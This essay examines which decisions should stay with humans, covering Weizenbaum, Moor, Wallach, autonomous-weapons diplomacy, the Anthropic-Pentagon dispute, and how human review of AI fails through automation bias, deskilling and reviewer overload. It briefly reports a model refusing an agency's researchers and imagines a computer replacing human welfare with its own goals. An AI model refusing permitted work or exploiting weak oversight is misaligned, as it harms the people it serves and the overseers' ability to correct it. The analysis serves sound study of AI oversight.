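Some people think humans should keep making a few decisions even if a machine would make them better. They believe results aren't all that matters in these decisions. If they were, an agency would have no good reason to keep people deciding once it had a machine that was more accurate than its staff and unlikely to fail badly.

"Better" here means better on a countable outcome, such as missed court dates or civilian deaths. Anyone who wants to reserve a decision for people has to explain what matters besides that outcome.

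### Weizenbaum on judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist, argued in a 1976 book that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, however capable the machines become. Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he distinguished deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement that draws on emotions and other non-mathematical factors. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn’t do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he wanted to keep from computers.

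He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and might get some of them right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. His argument therefore doesn't depend on computers making mistakes, and the bail study would not have changed his mind, since it compared only the results of releasing different people.

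Three years later, the philosopher James Moor quoted this passage and answered it in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He pointed out that "bases" could mean the machine's inner workings or the reasons it gives, and that Weizenbaum had not shown either to be unacceptable in every case. A well-informed outsider can be competent. A foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone born there, and a computer may choose the right drug without ever having had an infection. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules for treating bacterial infections. Experts accepted 75% of its recommendations in an early evaluation, and it could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice.

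Moor's answer works well for infections, but less clearly for large language models, which can produce a persuasive justification for almost anything. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its advice, but a language model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it produced the answer. Moor thought a computer might one day justify a legal ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. A machine could now write something like that, but it might not be good evidence of competence.

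A defender of Weizenbaum can also say that Moor missed the point by asking how good a computer's decisions are. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that these decisions differ in kind from a person's, whatever their quality. A person who harms me can wrong me, because people understand pain and death from the inside and can be moral agents. A computer that merely stores the fact that killing is wrong lacks this understanding.

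This explains why someone might want a human judge, but it doesn't show that a machine's decision wrongs nobody. If an office installs software that refuses valid claims, the people who installed it have wronged the claimants. Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI governance, wants AI systems to express their operators' intentions so that the operators can answer for how they use them. Weizenbaum's argument is therefore much stronger when people need somebody to weigh their particular case than when they mainly need a correct result, such as the right antibiotic.

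### Moor on goals and values

Moor thought that whether computers can make a given decision well is a factual question, and that for most decisions nobody yet knew the answer. A long record of wins and losses is enough to answer it when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses. But nobody can count the correct answers when the standards are fuzzy, as in marking essays, so the reasons for a decision matter more.

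Moor then rejected three plausible rules. One would keep computers away from any decision that people want to make themselves, but a medical computer might save so many lives that patients and doctors should give up the pleasure of deciding. Another would exclude computers wherever people are more competent, but a slightly worse machine may be preferable if the work is dangerous or unbearably dull. The third would forbid computers from making decisions that people cannot override. But if computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, except when passengers took over, he thought there would be a strong argument for not letting passengers take over.

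Moor's one prohibition was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by whether it serves those goals, but we have no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. A computer that replaced the goal of human welfare with computer welfare might pursue the new goal very competently, but that would not reassure us.

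Moor thought this prohibition would leave computers a great deal to decide, since people seldom change their basic goals. Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone could obey it, arguing in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that values are too intertwined with computer decisions for people to separate the two.

The benefits office's 5% threshold for fraud investigations shows what she may have in mind. At a score of exactly 5%, the office investigates 19 honest claimants for each dishonest one, so the threshold makes sense only if catching one false claim is worth troubling 19 honest people. Choosing the threshold therefore means setting a priority among values. If the software adjusts the threshold by itself to save money, a computer has set that priority, probably without anyone in the office noticing.

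Moor could reply that the head of the office should choose the ratio and let the software apply it. This is good advice when the trade-off comes down to one number. But an AI agent told to "settle this claim" has to make many such trade-offs, such as whether to pay a family today on incomplete evidence or wait a week for the landlord, and nobody could list them all in advance. A more realistic version of Moor's rule would require that people can find out which priorities a machine is in effect following, and change them.

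That version reserves more decisions for people than Moor expected, because people may rarely change their basic goals, but they change their priorities among those goals whenever they pass a budget. In his example of the cars, passengers might reasonably lose the power to take the wheel, but only as long as a legislature could still change how the cars weigh speed against safety, or take them off the road.

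### Wallach on killing

In his 2015 talk, Wallach said that machines must not make decisions that result in human deaths, and that we should treat such decisions as *malum in se*, Latin for "evil in itself". He was concerned with machines that both pick their targets and attack them without a person directly involved. People accepted slavery for thousands of years and now regard it as evil in itself, so he saw no reason they could not adopt another such principle.

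Human Rights Watch, which also opposes these weapons, called for a ban in 2012. Howard (2021), in *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13*, a set of slides on Wallach's book, summarises its core argument as being that morality requires emotion, computers cannot feel emotion, and so nobody may let them make ethical decisions. This argument is too broad, because it would also forbid software from ruling on housing benefit. Emotion can also do harm in war, where frightened or vengeful soldiers have killed many civilians.

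Wallach's principle doesn't need a premise about emotion, but one objection is that following it could lead to more deaths. Suppose crews attacking 100 military targets would kill ten bystanders, while an autonomous weapon would kill six. The principle forbids the weapon, so four more people would die. Slavery is wrong because of what it does to the enslaved, but a bystander's death is the same harm whether a gunner or a program chose the target.

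One reply is that killing in war is acceptable only if somebody has judged that the target is legitimate and that the likely harm to civilians is not excessive, and that nobody makes this judgement about a person whom a machine selects and kills. A military lawyer might answer that the commander made it in advance, by sending the weapon to a particular area and time. The disagreement is then about how specific the human judgement has to be. Sending a weapon after tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes seems to involve a good deal of judgement, whereas sending it after enemy fighters in a city for a month involves very little.

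It is hard to believe that the machine would still be evil in itself if it reliably saved four of every ten bystanders. The principle is easier to defend as a rule for existing armies. They test their own weapons, often in secret, and the enemy will try to deceive the machine in ways no test covered. If the rule allowed exceptions for sufficiently accurate weapons, every army would claim its weapons qualified. But this defence depends on facts about armies and machines that could change, so it supports a firm ban for now, which is less than Wallach claimed.

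### What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted principles under which humans remain responsible for the use of such weapons at all times. The treaty's 2021 review conference reaffirmed these principles but went no further, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The conference works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules. Forty countries wanted new law at the time but got only ten more days of talks.

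By the next review conference, in November 2026, around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening formal negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Activists told WFTV that armed drones able to strike on their own had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

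The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. Its resolutions show how widespread the concern is, but they are not binding.

US Department of Defense policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

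Wallach predicted in 2015 that arms control agreements would be difficult to reach and that inspections would be nearly useless, because a few lines of code, or a switch installed after the inspectors leave, could make a weapon autonomous. His first prediction has held up so far, and the talks have not progressed far enough to test the second. But his proposal to establish the moral principle through human rights bodies has the same weakness as inspections, because a state could hide the switch from its critics too. Human Rights Watch instead proposes a treaty negotiated outside the consensus process, like those on landmines and cluster munitions. That could produce firm rules sooner, though the countries that build the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

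### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to reserve this decision for humans by contract. The dispute began the previous autumn, when the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's AI model Claude on an internal platform. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that officials objected to terms forbidding mass surveillance of Americans and the building of autonomous weapons, and wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

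Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and his reasons for excluding autonomous weapons were closer to Moor's than to Wallach's. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current models were too unreliable and that proper guardrails did not exist. He offered to work with the military on reliability. His objection would no longer apply if the models and guardrails became good enough. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on different grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values, and did not suggest that better models would make it acceptable.

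Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Judging by their public statements, neither side wanted Claude to choose targets in 2026, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could put that limit in a contract.

The best argument for the Pentagon concerns accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. A company also can't be relied on to keep a decision reserved for humans, because it can change its terms whenever its interests change.

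This argument clearly supports the government's right to buy from another supplier, which Amodei accepted. But in March the government went further and formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of other contractors' military work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended this on television in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he considers a supplier a risk if weapons makers cannot use its product for what the military needs. He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two exceptions Amodei had described.

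The courts have disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. The court also held that the second law, unlike the first, did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

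One of the majority's reasons bears directly on delegation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the department feared people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but the worry is still reasonable because a model that stops working in the middle of a battle also affects who lives and dies. A limit meant to keep people in charge could take a decision away from the officer on the spot, though this is less dangerous if everyone knows about the limit beforehand.

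On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that companies could not promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. A final ruling would still leave open whether a machine may choose whom to kill, because the case is about the government's power over suppliers.

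### Launching nuclear weapons

Moor's demand for proof of competence is enough to support keeping nuclear launch decisions in human hands, even without Wallach's principle, because nobody can supply that proof. There is no long record of correct and incorrect nuclear launches, and exercises can only show that a machine does what the designers of the exercises thought was right. Moor wrote in 1979 that computers already made some of the decisions about launching missiles, and he worried that even their users might trust them too readily.

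A very accurate machine could still be too dangerous. Suppose a warning system has 100 false alarms a year and a machine correctly dismisses 99.99% of them. If the machine could launch missiles by itself, it would have about a 39% chance of starting a war by mistake within fifty years. If a person also had to agree, and independently caught nine out of ten of the machine's mistakes, the chance would fall to about 5%. A person alone might do worse than the machine alone, so the argument is for requiring both. It also assumes that the person has some way to doubt the machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved more missiles than the handful the satellite showed.

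Requiring both makes it more likely that a country will fail to answer a real attack. Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that this invites a surprise strike on a country's leaders, and that leaders who know their forces will respond without them have less reason to fire early. The concern is serious, but missile submarines with human crews can provide much the same assurance. Delaying a response also leaves time to correct a mistake that could not be corrected after a launch.

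In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rival powers have rarely agreed in public that a decision should be reserved for humans. The agreement was a statement by the two leaders, with no means of verification, and it did not settle how far AI may be involved in detecting an attack or advising a president who has a few minutes to respond.

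### Passing a criminal sentence

Criminal sentencing is a harder case, because a machine could plausibly improve on human judges and the mistakes are smaller and easier to correct. Suppose two men commit nearly identical burglaries. One judge gives the first man six months, and a stricter judge gives the second eighteen. A machine would give both twelve. The second man has a strong complaint against a system that keeps him in prison six extra months so that a human can decide.

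A criminal sentence depends partly on predictions, such as how likely a burglar is to offend again, and formulas are good at those. The rest is a judgement about what the offender deserves and how much weight to give to punishment, public safety and mercy. No later event will show whether a twelve-month sentence was correct. Under Moor's test these standards are fuzzy, so people would have to decide whether to trust the machine by judging the reasons it gives, and they would still have to set the priorities among the aims of punishment.

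Weizenbaum's argument gives a reason to keep human judges even though a legislature could set general sentencing priorities and let a machine apply them. A judge who sentences a burglar also tells him, on behalf of his community, that he did wrong, and he can try to persuade the judge that his case is different. Software can process what he says, but it isn't a member of that community and cannot blame him. However, many defendants get a few minutes with a hurried judge, and some would happily give that up for a shorter sentence.

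The case for a human judge is therefore much stronger for a prison term than for a parking fine, where hardly anyone wants a moral conversation. A court could reduce the drawbacks of keeping the judge by showing her the range of sentences in similar cases and asking her to give reasons if she goes outside it. The second burglar would then be less likely to get eighteen months. But if she starts imposing the middle of the range without considering the man in front of her, he will still face whatever drawbacks a human judge has and get very little of the benefit that was supposed to justify them.

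## Whether a human in the loop keeps control

A judge who imposes the middle of the sentencing range without considering the defendant still formally passes sentence. Many proposals for controlling AI ask for a "human in the loop", which means only that a person is involved at some point between the machine's output and its effect. How much that person controls depends on when they step in and what they have to work with.

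People can approve each action before it happens, watch the machine act and stop it if something looks wrong, or review its decisions afterwards. Each arrangement requires information, competence, time and the power to refuse, but in different forms:

| | Information | Competence | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The evidence behind the recommendation | Can work out the answer unaided | Enough for every case | Can say no without a penalty for the delay |
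| Monitoring with a veto | A live view in which unusual actions stand out | Can recognise a fault from its early signs | Enough between the first sign and the harm | Can stop the machine on a suspicion |
| Review afterwards | A record of what the machine knew and did | Can reconstruct what should have happened | Soon enough to repair the damage | Can reverse the decision and get the system changed |

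A reviewer needs information, experience, the authority to refuse and enough time, and one who lacks any of these gets little use out of the other three. An officer with the whole file, twenty years' experience and the right to refuse may still control very little if she has under ten minutes per claim.

### Meaningful human control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats adopted the phrase in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but it has no universally accepted definition.

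The best-known philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They deny that being in the loop is enough, since a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part in an attack without controlling it. Their account adapts a theory of free will on which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can regard as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

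- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and why others may justly blame them for the results.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The software that refused people with cash wages may have had a similar fault, if it had learned to look for payslips when the legal test is income. An officer who clicks "approve" doesn't fix this unless she would have noticed the difference.

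Under tracing, responsibility can begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a manager who buys software without asking how it works can't later excuse herself by saying she didn't understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

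On this account, a human in the loop is not necessary either. The reasons a system tracks may be those of a legislator or a designer, so a program that pays pensions exactly as the law requires could meet both conditions even if nobody approves the payments. The account does not specify whose reasons are relevant, and humans can fully control a system and still use it for something bad.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers could build. They propose four properties:

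- The system has explicit limits on the situations in which it operates, based on what it ought to do as well as what it can do.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities.
- The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Clear links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible, so that anyone investigating a harm can follow it back.

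The property about ability and authority requires that nobody have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The benefits officer with 250 claims a week doesn't meet this requirement, because she is responsible for every claim and has the authority to refuse any of them, but can assess only a few. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the similar example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but just signs off on an AI system's choices. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and they don't say how much of each is enough. That depends partly on how well people review machines' decisions in practice.

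### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person has to approve each one. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take about 83 hours a day. If reviewers can concentrate for six hours a day, the agency needs 14 of them. If 1% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 30% of those, they stop 30 errors a day, or about one for every 2.8 hours of review, and let the other 70 through.

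Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. The software makes 9,900 correct decisions a day. If the reviewers wrongly overturn 0.3% of them, they create about 30 new errors, which cancels out the 30 they caught. If they wrongly overturn 1%, the agency makes 169 errors a day, compared with 100 if it had no reviewers.

Giving reviewers more time per case would help, but the agency would soon need too many of them. Giving each decision the 24 minutes that the old benefits officers had would take 4,000 hours a day, or 667 reviewers, and the agency would then have little reason to use the software. AI companies face the same problem when agents write code faster than staff can read it. Tomašev and colleagues compare this problem to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise effectively. Studies of human organisations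 suggest that this number varies with the task and how much reliability matters, so no single ratio of agents to overseers is likely to be safe for every task.

### Automation bias

The 30% catch rate is an assumption. The real rate depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

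Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right 46% of the time and the least experienced group 20%. The radiologists were trained specialists and could see the image, so a wrong suggestion can mislead people who have both information and competence.

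People can also trust a machine too little. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of the results. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

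The result depended on who was better to begin with. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

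Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine. If so, human review becomes less useful as machines improve, even if the reviewers get no worse. A later trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, fits this pattern. In it, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, scoring 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

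These experiments measured average performance, though, and people mostly want oversight for other reasons. A reviewer who lowers accuracy on hotel reviews by four points might still be worth having if she would stop a rare disaster or if someone has to be accountable for the result. The results also varied widely, and nearly all of the AI systems tested left the final choice to a person. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that a reviewer makes decisions more accurate, but they don't show that an agency can safely do without one.

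### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Reviewers may become less competent over time. Tomašev and colleagues describe an old paradox of automation, in which machines take over the routine cases and leave people with the hard ones, but without the practice that would help them handle those.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it or not depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and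 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

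But the clinics also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the clinics did almost twice as many of these examinations in the second period. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients from the waiting list may have been different. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain this, since the software was there to point the adenomas out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

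A longer study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
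|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a 31% fall, outside this range, although they counted a different kind of growth. The Norwegian results are less certain for the inexperienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

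Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but it studied only six doctors.

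So a few months with a helpful machine probably don't ruin an expert's skills. That is only mildly reassuring for the benefits office, because these doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, whereas officers who approve recommendations may stop working out claims altogether, and new officers might never learn how. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this too, since juniors usually learn from the simple tasks that organisations automate first. They suggest giving people some work that a machine could have done, which would preserve the skill but slightly reduce efficiency.

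### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two government scandals show how oversight can fail both when an agency removes its reviewers and when it keeps them.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to find people it thought it had overpaid. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depended on actual income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income.

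Staff used to investigate about 20,000 such mismatches a year. Under Robodebt, the government sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and people had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The error was in arithmetic that any trained officer could have explained, but the government had removed most of those officers from the process.

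People could still appeal, and in 2017 a member of an appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped the scheme, which ran for two more years. The tribunal could reverse individual decisions but could not force changes to the system. In the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Robodebt tracked the government's wish to save money quite well, but not the law.

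From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed the riskiest ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the officials saw a high score that gave them reason to be suspicious but got no explanation of why the model had picked the file.

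Many parents then had to repay one or more years of benefits over small mistakes such as a missing signature. Officials believed the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed with them until 2019. The affair financially ruined tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The software was only partly responsible, because people chose and applied the harsh penalties. But the reviewers lacked information about the scores and believed they had no power to reduce a penalty, so hiring more of them would have changed very little.

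### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

- The policies rely on people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
- The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
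- The policies therefore give false reassurance, which lets governments adopt faulty algorithms that they could not otherwise justify.
- When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line reviewer instead of the agency or the supplier.

The evidence on automation bias supports his claim about what people can do, though less strongly where the reviewers are better than the machine. His claim about false reassurance is harder to prove, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised a human reviewer. It is plausible, since promising that an official checks every case is an effective way to reassure a worried parliament, and few people will ask how much time the official has for each one.

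Robodebt dropped its reviewers, and Green's argument would be dangerous if agencies took it as a reason to do the same. He instead proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Before it cut any posts, the benefits office could have produced such evidence cheaply by giving a few officers 250 claims for a week and planting errors in some of them.

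### What helps reviewers

The most popular remedy is an interface that shows the machine's explanation or confidence level, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Interfaces that make people think first look more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several, including one that asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. People followed wrong advice less often with these interfaces than when they simply saw an explanation, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. An office that lets its staff choose the interface may therefore end up with a less effective one. Tomašev and colleagues would add this kind of friction only when a case is uncertain or important, because they warn that overseers who get too many requests will start approving them automatically.

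Selective review concentrates attention in the same way. Suppose the agency's software can identify its 1,000 least certain decisions of the day, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. Reviewers can now spend five minutes on each case in the same 83 hours. If this raises the catch rate to 70%, they stop 42 errors instead of 30. Breast screening provides good evidence for selective review. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, software picked out the riskiest mammograms for two radiologists to read, while most of the others got one reader instead of the usual two. The radiologists found 244 cancers with 44% fewer readings, compared with 203 under the usual system.

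However, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram in that trial. In the agency's case, nobody would look at the other 9,000 decisions, which contain 40 errors. These may include the worst ones, because a system with a wrong rule will not flag the resulting decisions as uncertain. Robodebt's averaging, for example, would never have produced an uncertain case. The agency should therefore also review some of these decisions at random. If it checked 100 a day thoroughly, it would find about nine errors in twenty working days, which might be enough to notice that they had something in common.

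The planted errors that Pistillo and colleagues suggest for measuring real authority may also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of software that is 99% accurate face the same low rate, since only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong. Airports respond by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. An agency could do the same with wrong recommendations, as long as it kept the ones reviewers missed from taking effect. If the reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%,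 assuming that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

Some reviewers see the error and say nothing. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in rank or experience can stop a junior from challenging a senior. An officer who disagrees with software that is usually right may be similarly reluctant to object. Airlines train co-pilots to speak up, which appears to improve how crews behave, although its effect on accidents is hard to prove. Appointing an official dissenter is probably less effective. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups thought more creatively when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

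Dissent also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Australian tribunal member understood the problem, had time to consider it, and ruled correctly, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. A rule suspending the averaging after, say, three such rulings, until a court had settled the question, could have stopped Robodebt two years earlier.

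## How delegation can become impossible to reverse

Australia could pay benefits without Robodebt, so its government could end the scheme once it chose to. In a worse situation, people would know that a machine was making bad decisions but could not safely stop it. The machine might act too quickly for anyone to correct it, or people might depend on it so heavily that stopping it would do more harm than its mistakes.

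### Machines too fast to correct

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He was responding to many people at the time who assumed that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, so its makers could always step in.

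He also thought that a machine could escape control without being cleverer than its owner if it worked faster than the owner could understand. Someone who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may discover that he should have stopped six months ago only when the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his body. Similarly, an off switch is little use if "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

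The harm from a fault depends on how many decisions it affects each week and how long people take to notice and stop it. If 2% of the benefits office's claimants earn their wages in cash and the software wrongly refuses that 2%, then at 950 claims a week it will refuse nearly 2,000 households in two years. An officer who made the same mistake but handled 100 claims a week would refuse about 200 in that time.

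This argument shows that correction may come late, but not that it becomes impossible. The bottle maker can still turn off his factory, and the office can still stop the refusals. Delegation becomes irreversible only if people also cannot do without the machine.

### Sliding into dependence

The best-known statement of that worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but thought the reasoning in the passage had some merit.

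Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, while society became too complex for people to make the necessary decisions intelligently. People would then be unable to turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". He expected this to happen without people deliberately surrendering power or machines seizing it.

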